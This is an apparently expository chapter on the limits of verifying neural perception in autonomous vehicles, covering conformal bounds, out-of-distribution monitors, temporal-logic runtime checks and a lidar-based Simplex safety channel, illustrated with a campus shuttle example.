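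The proof shows that when the gap shrinks to d, the rear car will stop without hitting the front car if it responds as the rule requires and the front car brakes no harder than B. Similar rules cover cars that approach from the side or have right of way. The rules are meant to ensure that a car following them never causes a collision, although another driver may still run into it.

All of this assumes the car knows the gap and both speeds. When its perception system misses the car ahead, the formula has no value for v₂, so the rule requires no braking. The 2017 paper treats sensing errors separately and proposes using several independent sensing systems to make them rare, but the systems' failures may not be independent.

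RSS does allow for people the car cannot see. Near a parked van, for example, the car has to assume that a pedestrian might step out at up to some reasonable speed, and slow down accordingly. This works because the car can detect the van and calculate which area it hides. When a detector mistakes a person for background, the car does not treat that area as hidden, so the rule does not require it to slow down.

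### Calculating the risk of a given detector

If a detector cannot meet a strict contract, developers can ask what its actual error rate implies for the vehicle. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Like the shuttle, the car brakes only while its detector reports the obstacle. Its speed and distance from the obstacle determine whether it brakes lightly or fully.

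They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins. For each bin, they count how often the detector found the obstacle and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of detection. If it found the obstacle in 90 of 100 frames, for example, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.95. They then widen each interval, because the detection probability also changes within a bin as the car gets closer. They fit a smooth curve to all the data to estimate how much to widen the intervals.

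These intervals go into a model of the car's motion and braking. A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a model, then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision that the intervals permit. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these limits, at a confidence the user chooses, provided that the widening was large enough. They assume this condition holds and leave its theoretical justification to future work.

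They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with a version of the YOLO11 network as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches to the obstacle at a constant 6 metres per second. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and used its braking controller. It crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true probability of a crash between 62 and 70 per cent.

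The calculated limits contained this result for every bin width tested. Limits from an earlier method, which used the observed detection rates without confidence intervals, never contained it. Using confidence intervals without the widening step worked only when the bins were small. The verification therefore gave correct limits for a car that hits the obstacle two times out of three, but analysing the controller correctly did not improve the detector.

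In the model, the chance of each detection also depends only on the car's current state, not on whether earlier detections failed. The model would therefore badly underestimate the risk if a rare condition such as glare hid the obstacle throughout some approaches, as in the previous section's example. The CARLA experiment used the same obstacle each time, so it probably contained little variation of this kind.

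### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to bound its next error. It does not assume a particular distribution of errors, only that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent encounters drawn from one operational profile meet this condition.

Suppose the developers record 19 encounters with the shuttle and measure the true distances with a separate instrument. For each encounter, they note the largest percentage error in the reported distance before the 12-metre mark. In order of size, the errors are

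1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 16

The developers want a bound that holds in 90 per cent of encounters. With N recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of α, the rule is to take the error in position

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 11 per cent. This works because, if we add the next encounter to the list, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has an 18/20, or 90 per cent, chance of taking one of the first 18.

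The developers can now use this bound, which holds at a known rate, in the braking proof in place of an assumption that nobody could prove. They raise the threshold to 1.11 × 12 ≈ 13.3 metres, and the shuttle stops in time with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

For a 99 per cent bound, the rule gives 20 × 0.99 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20. The list has no 20th error, so the bound is infinite. To get a finite bound, the developers would need at least 99 encounters for 99 per cent, and at least 9,999 for a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

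### What coverage leaves out

If the detector had completely missed one of the 19 pedestrians, the developers should have recorded an infinite error for that encounter. If this had been the pedestrian with the 16 per cent error, the largest error would be infinite, but the 18th error would still be 11 per cent and the braking threshold would not change. A conformal bound limits errors only in the share of cases it covers, so in the remaining cases a complete miss counts the same as an error of 12 per cent.

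The promised share is also an average over all encounters like those in the calibration data, the recorded cases used to set the bound. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, and the detector fails to find any of them. If the bound holds for 99.5 per cent of everyone else, the overall coverage is

0.995 × 0.995 + 0.005 × 0 ≈ 0.99

The developers could truthfully claim 99 per cent coverage for a shuttle that never brakes for a wheelchair, because a system can reach that figure while failing every time on a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of encounters. In the long-tail example, all the unusual scenes together account for only 0.1 per cent, so a system could fail in every one of them and still meet the 99 per cent figure.

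One remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each group. A 99 per cent bound for wheelchair users requires at least 99 recorded encounters with them, which takes about 20,000 encounters overall. But for a kind of scene that occurs once in a million encounters, the shuttle would need more than 5,000 years to collect 99 examples. The developers also have to know in advance which groups to separate. More generally, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues have shown that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual input when the inputs vary continuously.

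The promise is an average in another respect too. A team that repeated the whole procedure many times, with new calibration data each time, would achieve at least 90 per cent coverage on average. Any single set of 19 encounters may be a lucky one with few large errors. The probability that its 18th error covers less than 90 per cent of future encounters is

0.9¹⁹ + 19 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.42

More data narrows the spread around 90 per cent. But for rare failures, the bound depends on the few largest errors, and even 9,999 encounters leave a 37 per cent chance that the true failure rate is above 1 in 10,000. Conformal prediction seems to need far less data than the 30,000 failure-free encounters in the previous section because those gave a higher level of confidence, 95 per cent.

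### From error bounds to reachable positions

A braking shuttle makes one decision, but a vehicle that steers continuously can accumulate errors. Reachability analysis calculates all the states the vehicle could be in after each step and checks that none is unsafe. Each step adds uncertainty from perception, so if the bound on perception error is loose, the sets of possible states soon grow too large for the analysis to prove the vehicle safe.

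*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) makes the sets smaller by using different bounds in different places. A car's lidar, for instance, may work well in a straight corridor but badly near a corner. The method divides the vehicle's possible states into regions, takes each recorded run's largest error in each region, and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. Each run contributes only one number per region, so the errors within a run do not need to be independent. The regions' permitted failure rates must add up to the overall rate α.

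The final guarantee is that

P(the vehicle stays in the calculated sets throughout the run) ≥ 1 − α

The calculated sets contain every state the vehicle can reach while the error bounds hold, so the vehicle can leave them only if a bound fails at some step. The probability of that is at most α.

Geng and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two vehicles, with α set at 5 per cent. The first was the car in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. A neural network estimated its position from blurred images. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to take a corner. For each vehicle they recorded 4,000 runs, half for calibration and half for testing. The table compares their smallest sets with the smallest from an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of position.

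| Vehicle | Bounds vary with | Total size of sets | Test runs within bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | position | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | position | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the sets shrank by about a fifth, but the computation took five times as long. For the racing car, they were almost the same size, although the new method could prove a distance of 21 centimetres from the wall instead of 20. The coverage figures just below 95 per cent are consistent with the theory, because coverage with a single calibration set may fall short.

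In Geng and colleagues' experiment with blurred images, the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the conformal assumption still held. They describe it as a test under distribution shift because the network had not trained on blurred images. The experiment shows that conformal bounds can handle a network that performs badly in a known way, but it does not test what happens when the images change after calibration.

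A failure rate of 5 per cent per run would also be far too high for the shuttle. If the developers split an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 equally among nine regions, the number used in the racing car's best result, each region's rate would be 1 in 90,000. They would then need at least 89,999 recorded runs to get finite bounds.

### Acting safely on several possible answers

Conformal prediction can also make a classifier return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. An unclear image might produce the set {pedestrian, shadow}, and a cautious controller would then brake.

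In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to an aircraft that must follow a taxiway's centreline. They first build a shield, a list of permitted actions for each position, as if the aircraft always knew its position. The shield permits an action if, with the best possible steering afterwards, the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far is at most a limit λ. During operation, the network returns a set of possible positions, and the aircraft may take only actions that the shield permits in all of them.

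Scarbro and colleagues used a simulated small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and trained a network to assign each to one of 15 states, which combine five sideways positions with three headings. They set aside 15 per cent of the images for calibration, then calculated the probabilities of success and failure over up to 30 steps at coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent.

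Failure was generally less likely with the sets than with a shield that trusted the network's single best answer. But the aircraft could now get stuck, because sometimes no action was safe for every position in the set. At 95 per cent coverage this was uncommon, and the aircraft completed its run more often than without the sets. At the higher coverage levels the sets were larger, and the aircraft was very likely to get stuck. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, but it would be less so for an aircraft about to land.

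The guarantee is weaker than the experiment might suggest. Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on failure only for an aircraft with perfect perception that never gets stuck. Over n steps, its probability of failure is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiment, and n = 30, this limit is 96 per cent. The paper leaves a corresponding result for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes which positions the aircraft visits, so the images it encounters in use no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration images. This breaks the condition on which the conformal guarantee depends. Developers can collect new images with the shield in place and recalibrate, but the new bounds change the shield's behaviour again.

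Sets of possible labels would do little for the student behind the cardboard, because the shuttle's detector has to detect an object at that place in the image before the object can be classified. If it detects nothing there, there is no set that could include "pedestrian".

### Checking the assumption somewhere new

Every guarantee in this section was calibrated in one environment. Peper and colleagues assess whether such a guarantee still applies in another. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they model perception by intervals of error probabilities, and they calculate a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle succeeds. They then record runs in the new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there lie within the original intervals. This gives a level of confidence in the lower limit, such as 70 per cent confidence that the vehicle succeeds at least 58 per cent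 of the time.

In their main experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In four unshifted environments, the vehicle succeeded in every run, and confidence in the model was between 65 and 78 per cent. They then added a constant error to the estimates in ten shifted environments. The success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and confidence was zero in all ten.

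This separation is less impressive than it looks. Even the smallest shift in the results made the vehicle fail half the time, and an operator would probably notice that without a statistical test. A warning would be most useful for smaller shifts, but Peper and colleagues excluded these because they could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model.

The confidence figures are also medians over the small regions into which they divided the vehicle's surroundings. They chose the median because regions with little data would otherwise lower the result. But perception could fail completely in almost half of the regions without affecting the median, so the check can miss a local failure, just as average coverage can miss a rare group. Their theorem covers a stricter version of the check that uses the worst region instead of the median.

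Each check in this experiment compared the estimates with the true positions over 1,000 recorded runs. The shuttle's developers could run such a check before moving to a second campus, but it would not detect, while a shuttle is on the road, that its detector is wrong about the current frame.

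## Can the system notice an input it is getting wrong?

A shuttle on the road can't check its detector's output against the pedestrian's true position, but it can carry a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm during operation when inputs or outputs look wrong. Some monitors score how unusual the input is, while others test the output against rules, for example that pedestrians do not vanish between frames. To make much difference to safety, a monitor has to work in the rare scenes that cause almost all of the misses in the long-tail example.

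### Scoring how unusual an image is

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. A monitor of this type computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One of the simplest scores is the network's own confidence. A classifier produces a number f for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

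share of class k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c), summed over every class c

If the numbers for "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "background" are 4, 1 and 0, the largest share is 0.94. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, the largest share is 0.39, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm. Another common score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the network's internal description of the image lies from the average for the nearest class, allowing for how much images of that class normally vary.

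PixOOD, a more recent method, scores each small patch of the image, so it also shows where the anomaly is. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A pretrained vision network divides the image into patches, 14 by 14 pixels in one version, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. For every known class, such as road or car, the method then computes a class score with a small additional network and measures the distance from the patch to the most similar of 1,000 stored examples of that class.

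During training, the developers fit a bell-shaped distribution to these pairs of values for normal patches of each class. For a new patch, the method calculates a ratio r_c, which is high when the pair is typical of class c. It then looks up F_c, the share of normal patches of that class whose ratio is no higher. The anomaly score is

s = 1 − max F_c(r_c), taking the maximum over all classes c

A patch of cracked tarmac might match "road" best, with a higher ratio than 30 per cent of normal road patches, which gives it a score of 0.7. A patch of a fallen tyre might match "car" best, but with a higher ratio than only 0.4 per cent of normal car patches, which gives it a score of 0.996. A threshold of 0.99 flags the tyre but not the tarmac. It also flags as many as 1 per cent of normal patches, and an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels contains more than 10,000 patches.

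### Results on driving scenes

Researchers usually report two figures for such methods. The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that the method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over different thresholds. The table gives de Martino and colleagues' results for PixOOD on two sets of camera images.

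| Test images | Area scored | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, small obstacles on roads | Road only | 87.5% | 1.8% |
| LostAndFound | Whole image | 0.2% | 70.5% |
| OSDaR-AR, artificial obstacles on railways | Whole image | 56.8% | 29.8% |

The first two rows come from the same network and the same 1,203 images. Road benchmarks usually ignore everything outside the road area, and PixOOD raises most of its false alarms there, among buildings and vegetation. The shuttle's developers could use a map of the fixed route to ignore these areas too, but the monitor would then overlook a person at the roadside who is about to step into the road. The railway result also depends on large images. A version that runs at 75 frames per second on an embedded computer has an average precision of 39.5 per cent.

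Adding a lidar helps, but false alarms remain a problem. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined lidar with eight cameras and was tested on 1,960 lidar scans from the Spotting the Unexpected benchmark, in which only 87,499 of the 194 million points belonged to anomalies. Compared with an earlier lidar-only method, it raised average precision from 27.5 to 35.7 per cent and cut the FPR95, the share of normal points flagged when 95 per cent of anomalous points are caught, from 34.9 to 10.6 per cent. At that detection rate it still flagged 20.55 million normal points, about 10,500 per scan, and only about 1 flagged point in 250 was anomalous.

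Simple scores do much worse on roads than these specialised methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine detections and false alarms into a number out of 100, on the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. On the benchmark's road-obstacle images, softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance score below 12, while a recent method designed for road scenes scores 69.8.

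Some of these benchmarks are also very small. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) reports 60 images in RoadAnomaly and 110 in the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, 100 of them in the test set. Even if a method found the anomaly in all 100 test images, the rule n ≈ 3 / p would only support the claim that it misses fewer than about 3 per cent of similar anomalies.

### Learning from normal data alone

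Developers have to choose a score without knowing what future anomalies will look like. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether an algorithm can learn to detect anomalies from normal data alone. They define the error of a monitor as

R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where α is the share of inputs that are anomalous, R_in is the error on normal inputs and R_out is the error on anomalous ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest value its type of model allows as the normal training data increase. The algorithm must achieve this for every combination of normal and anomalous inputs under consideration.

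Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the best way to detect anomalies for every possible combination of normal and anomalous inputs. One reason is that the same input may sometimes be normal and sometimes anomalous. Suppose a dark upright shape appears in 10 per cent of the shuttle's normal images and 50 per cent of its anomalous ones, and the monitor can classify all other images perfectly. If α is the share of images that are anomalous, accepting the shape as normal produces an error rate of 0.5α, and flagging it produces an error rate of 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is therefore better when α is below 1/6, and flagging is better when it is above. But the training data contain no anomalies, so they are the same whatever α is, and the algorithm cannot learn from them which choice is better.

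The developers do know that anomalies are rare on their route. Using that knowledge would settle the choice, but unhelpfully, because accepting the shape every time would then give the lowest average error.

Detection can be unlearnable even if normal and anomalous inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, for a standard type of neural network, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can record only finitely many images, so the shuttle's monitor meets this condition. But one algorithm that satisfies the definition of learnability flags every image it did not receive in training. Sensor noise makes practically every frame different, so that monitor would raise an alarm on practically every frame until the training data included nearly every image the camera could record in normal use.

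Detection can be learnable when all anomalies are at least some minimum distance from every normal input. For example, handwritten digits are far from the photographs of animals and vehicles used to train a network. Road anomalies are often much closer to normal inputs, since a frame with a student behind cardboard is mostly an ordinary picture of the route. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every situation.

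Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits for the AUC, a measure that does not depend on α. The AUC is the probability that a random normal input receives a more normal score than a random anomalous one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which allows the amount of training data needed to vary from case to case. This may help explain why detection often works reasonably well in practice, but developers who don't know which anomalies to expect still cannot tell when they have enough data.

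### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common scores do not measure whether an input is unusual. Softmax confidence measures uncertainty about which known class the input belongs to. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal description of the input is from those of the training images. A network learns only the features that help separate its known classes, and these may not distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one.

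In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. They then showed it dogs, which it had never seen. Its internal descriptions of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Networks can also be unsure about familiar images, such as those containing objects from several classes. Across 14 larger networks, thresholds for confidence-based scores that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

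Li and colleagues also found problems with the usual remedies. Larger networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, but progress was slow. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a sample of anomalies improved detection on most of their tests, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the anomalies in training resembled those in use, and they mention driving as a field where each anomaly is different.

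Most of these experiments involve classifying whole images, but PixOOD's results within the road area suggest that a specialised monitor can find many real obstacles. Even a monitor that recognised every unusual input might still miss the detector's mistakes. During the campus carnival, the shuttle may meet someone in a dragon costume whom the detector finds easily, so an alarm would be unnecessary. On an ordinary evening, the detector may miss a person in a grey coat in front of a grey wall, and the monitor may find nothing unusual because many training images show grey coats and grey walls.

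Li and colleagues want developers to decide whether they need a network that copes with changed inputs or one that detects them. For mild changes, such as a noisier image, coping is usually better. Training for one can undermine the other, because if a network ignores the difference between a clean and a noisy image, a monitor has less to detect.

A monitor can also be trained to predict mistakes directly. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) train a second model to estimate the perception system's error from the raw sensor data. The robot collects the training examples itself by looking for disagreements between the outputs of different sensors, or of the same sensor at different times. On real robot data, the method predicted errors in depth and position well and helped reduce them. But the second model can learn only from mistakes that these comparisons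 expose, and a scene that occurs once in a million encounters provides hardly any examples.

### Checking the output against rules

Comparisons between sensors or between frames can also serve as checks in their own right. Developers can write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("in the next frame") to ordinary logic. The shuttle gets 0.8 metres closer to a standing pedestrian between frames. A rule that such a pedestrian must neither vanish nor jump is

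G( P → X( P ∧ |d − (d⁻ − 0.8)| ≤ 0.5 ) )

P means that the object list contains a pedestrian in the shuttle's path, d is the reported distance, and d⁻ is the distance reported one frame earlier. Under this rule, if a pedestrian is on the list now, one must also be on the list in the next frame, within half a metre of the expected distance. A practical rule would also allow for people who walk out of the path and for changes in the shuttle's speed.

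The table applies the rule to four invented errors, all involving a person who stands still in the path. Distances are in metres.

| Frame | True distance | Flicker | Jump | Missed in every frame | Steady wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | pedestrian, 20.1 | pedestrian, 20.1 | nothing | post, 20.1 |
| 2 | 19.2 | pedestrian, 19.2 | pedestrian, 19.2 | nothing | post, 19.2 |
| 3 | 18.4 | nothing | pedestrian, 24.9 | nothing | post, 18.4 |
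| 4 | 17.6 | pedestrian, 17.5 | pedestrian, 17.5 | nothing | post, 17.5 |
| 5 | 16.8 | pedestrian, 16.8 | pedestrian, 16.8 | nothing | post, 16.8 |
| Result | | alarm at frame 3 | alarms at frames 3 and 4 | no alarm | no alarm |

The flicker breaks the rule because a pedestrian on the list in frame 2 is absent in frame 3. In the next column, the expected distance in frame 3 is 18.4 metres but the reported distance is 24.9 metres, an error of 6.5 metres. The jump back in frame 4 breaks the rule again.

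The last two columns are the dangerous ones, and both satisfy the rule because a statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, P is false in every frame and the rule is always satisfied. The proof about the braking controller has the same gap.

More rules would catch more errors. A rule that posts do not move would expose the wrong label, but only once the person started walking. The shuttle follows a fixed route, so it could also compare posts with a map. Requiring every pedestrian to be between 0.5 and 2.3 metres tall would remove some phantom pedestrians, but it would also reject a correct detection of someone lying on the road. Rules about plausible objects come from people's ideas of what is normal, so they can be wrong in unusual scenes.

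A rule that compares camera and lidar output can catch more errors because it does not depend on the camera's detector to find the pedestrian first. For example, it might require every solid object that the lidar finds in the path to have a matching entry in the camera's output. The sheet of cardboard reflects laser light, so this rule could catch the student whom the camera missed. The rule would still miss the error if the lidar software discarded the same object, or if the camera reported a harmless object in that position.

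Most symbolic checks miss long-tail errors because the causes of these errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, which makes the detector's output wrong but consistent. In the long-tail example, about 50 of every 51 missed pedestrians are in tail scenes. Suppose the detector never finds these 50 people, but finds the other one briefly before losing them. The rule then raises an alarm for only 1 of the 51. In practice, the detector will probably list some of the 50 in at least one frame, which is enough for the rule to detect that they have vanished.

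### A monitor tested in simulation

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a test of a monitor of this kind. Its system, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), turns rules written in temporal logic into small programs that check a detector's output as it runs. The test used the YOLOv4 detector in the CARLA simulator. The rule required the detector's confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames for any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent as much computing time as the detector.

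The test covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In the difficult ones, the detector failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5 per cent). In one of the failures it caught, glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor could catch this because the detector had found the pedestrian before the glare began.

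In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must not label an actual pedestrian "statue". A program can check this rule in a simulator, where it can look up which objects are pedestrians, but on the road the monitor would need a correct pedestrian detector to apply the rule.

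The 93.5 per cent is also weaker evidence than it appears. Yang and Wang write that they measured the detector's reliability by logging each time its output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. A correctly programmed monitor should find every such violation, so the figure mainly reflects what share of the failures in these scenarios were of a type the rule describes. With only 31 failures, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 99 per cent. The 100 ordinary runs without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3 per cent per run. At that rate, the shuttle could have one or two false alarms a day in its 50 encounters.

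### What a good score asserts

The two types of monitor support different claims when they raise no alarm. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 methods for checking the behaviour of robots and grouped them by who or what makes the judgement:

| Source of the judgement | Basis of a good score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The person judged that the robot did the task well | Costly, and people can disagree |
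| A written rule or proof | The behaviour met the stated criterion | The criterion, the estimated positions or the assumed physics may be wrong |
| A separate trained model | The model judged the behaviour to be good | The model may not work beyond its training data |
| The robot's own model | Internal signals, such as confidence, look normal | These signals describe the model, so their link to the task is indirect |

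The survey covers robots' actions more than their perception, but the distinctions apply to the shuttle. Softmax confidence belongs in the last row. The rule about vanishing pedestrians belongs in the second row, and its result is only as reliable as the positions on the object list, which come from the detector that the rule is supposed to check.

Temporal-logic rules can be scored with a number instead of a pass or fail. Wan and colleagues describe this number, the satisfaction margin, as positive when the behaviour meets the rule and negative when it breaks it, and its size shows how close the behaviour came to the boundary. In the jump example, the margin is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 metres in frame 2 and 0.5 − 6.5 = −6 metres in frame 3. A small positive margin can give an early warning, but a pedestrian who is never on the list has no reported distance, so no margin can be calculated.

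Wan and colleagues conclude that checks that need few resources, run fast and are always available generally reveal less about whether the robot has done its task. The shuttle needs a check within a fraction of a second, so a person cannot be asked about every frame.

### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate monitor can be hard to use if the errors it looks for are very rare. Suppose 1 frame in a million is anomalous, and the monitor flags 99 per cent of anomalous frames and 1 per cent of normal ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

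0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. At ten frames per second, a false alarm comes every 10 seconds on average, and a real one about every 28 hours. The assumed rarity is realistic for the shuttle. With 50 encounters in an eight-hour day and 35 frames in each, the long-tail example produces about 6 tail frames in a million.

Catching the last 1 per cent of anomalous frames would hardly change this result. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about 1 normal frame in a million, 10,000 times fewer than it does now.

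Filtering over time can help. Suppose the shuttle responds only when the monitor flags five frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, and the shuttle would respond to a false alarm about once every 30 years. It would still respond to about 95 per cent of anomalies that lasted exactly five frames, and to more of those that lasted longer.

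But false alarms have persistent causes too, such as a new poster or an odd shadow that stays in view as the shuttle approaches. If they come in runs of 20 frames on average, false alarms in 1 per cent of frames amount to one run every 200 seconds, and most of these runs pass the filter. The filter also takes time, and the shuttle travels 3.2 metres between the first and fifth frames. If a pedestrian appears 14 metres ahead, that leaves 10.8 metres, which is less than the 12 metres the shuttle needs to stop.

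A mild response makes the remaining false alarms easier to tolerate. An emergency stop every 200 seconds would make the shuttle unusable and could injure its passengers. Slowing to 4 metres per second for 5 seconds would delay the shuttle by only about 2.5 seconds per alarm, or little more than 1 per cent of its journey time.

Slowing down also gives the shuttle time to gather more evidence. If the monitor first flags an object 40 metres ahead, the filter passes the alarm at about 37 metres, and the shuttle has slowed to 4 metres per second with about 27 metres left. It needs only 4 metres to stop from that speed, so it has almost 6 seconds, or more than 50 frames, before it must decide. If the detector recognises a pedestrian in that time, the braking controller stops the shuttle as usual. If the object remains unexplained, the shuttle can stop anyway. But it would also stop for the new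 poster if the poster seemed to be in its path, and someone would have to check before it could continue.

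## Does a second, verified channel cover the first one's failures?

A monitor can slow the shuttle down for an object that the detector doesn't recognise, but someone still has to find out whether the object is a poster or a person. The developers could instead add a second channel that finds obstacles by a simpler method and can apply the brakes itself. If the method is simple enough to verify formally, the second channel might stop the shuttle in the rare scenes where the neural network fails.

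### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers use a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance controller, which may be too complicated to verify, with a simpler verified one. The complicated controller runs the machine until an alarm signals that the machine may cross a stated safety limit, and then the simple controller takes over. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switching rule, but not the complicated controller.

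A reserve controller that read the same object list would not help the shuttle, because a pedestrian missing from the list would be missing for both controllers. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the reserve controller its own obstacle detector. The paper reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with published investigation reports. In all four, the system had missed or ignored an obstacle in the car's path.

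Their design has a mission layer, which drives the vehicle with the usual neural networks, and a safety layer, which uses a conventional algorithm to search lidar data for obstacles. If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the mission layer has missed and the vehicle could hit, it brakes the vehicle.

### Finding obstacles without recognising them

The safety layer does not need the formula for recognising pedestrians that nobody could write for the shuttle's detector. A vehicle avoids collisions if its position x stays outside the areas O₁ to O_M that the obstacles occupy:

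x(t) ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M at every time t

This condition depends only on the combined area, so the safety layer must locate obstacles but doesn't have to identify them. The developers also need a firm limit on how much the safety layer can overestimate distances, because an overestimate makes the vehicle brake late.

The algorithm, Depth Clustering, uses a lidar whose lasers are stacked vertically, each at a slightly different angle. In each direction, it starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring points. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 on an upright surface. If it changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm treats the new point as part of an obstacle.

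Bansal and colleagues first published the proof in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). Suppose at least two beams hit an upright obstacle on a flat road. The slope is 0 degrees along the road, some angle α from the road to the first point on the obstacle, and 90 degrees between the two points on the obstacle. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90 − α, which add up to 90 degrees, so at least one change is 45 degrees or more, well above the 10-degree threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it exactly when α is more than 10 degrees. Other versions of the theorem cover sloping surfaces, sloping roads, raised obstacles and small errors in the lidar's measurements.

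Suppose the shuttle's lidar sits 2.2 metres above the road and spreads 64 beams evenly over 20 degrees. At a distance of 12 metres, neighbouring beams are about 7 centimetres apart, so at least two of them hit any upright surface taller than 14 centimetres. The student's sheet of cardboard is easily tall enough, and someone lying on the road probably is too. For the lidar that Bansal and colleagues analysed, any obstacle at least half a metre tall was certain to be detected out to 75 metres.

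The theorem has several conditions:

| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Every beam that hits something solid returns a measurable echo | Fog, smoke, dust and rain; extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces |
| The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it | Objects narrower than about 17 centimetres at 75 metres, or 3 centimetres at 12 metres |
| The lowest beam reaches the road in front of the obstacle | Anything closer than 6.7 metres |
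| The obstacle's surface is steeper than 10 degrees | Gentle ramps |

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The complete program then groups points into objects and filters out noise, and no proof shows that these steps never discard a real obstacle.

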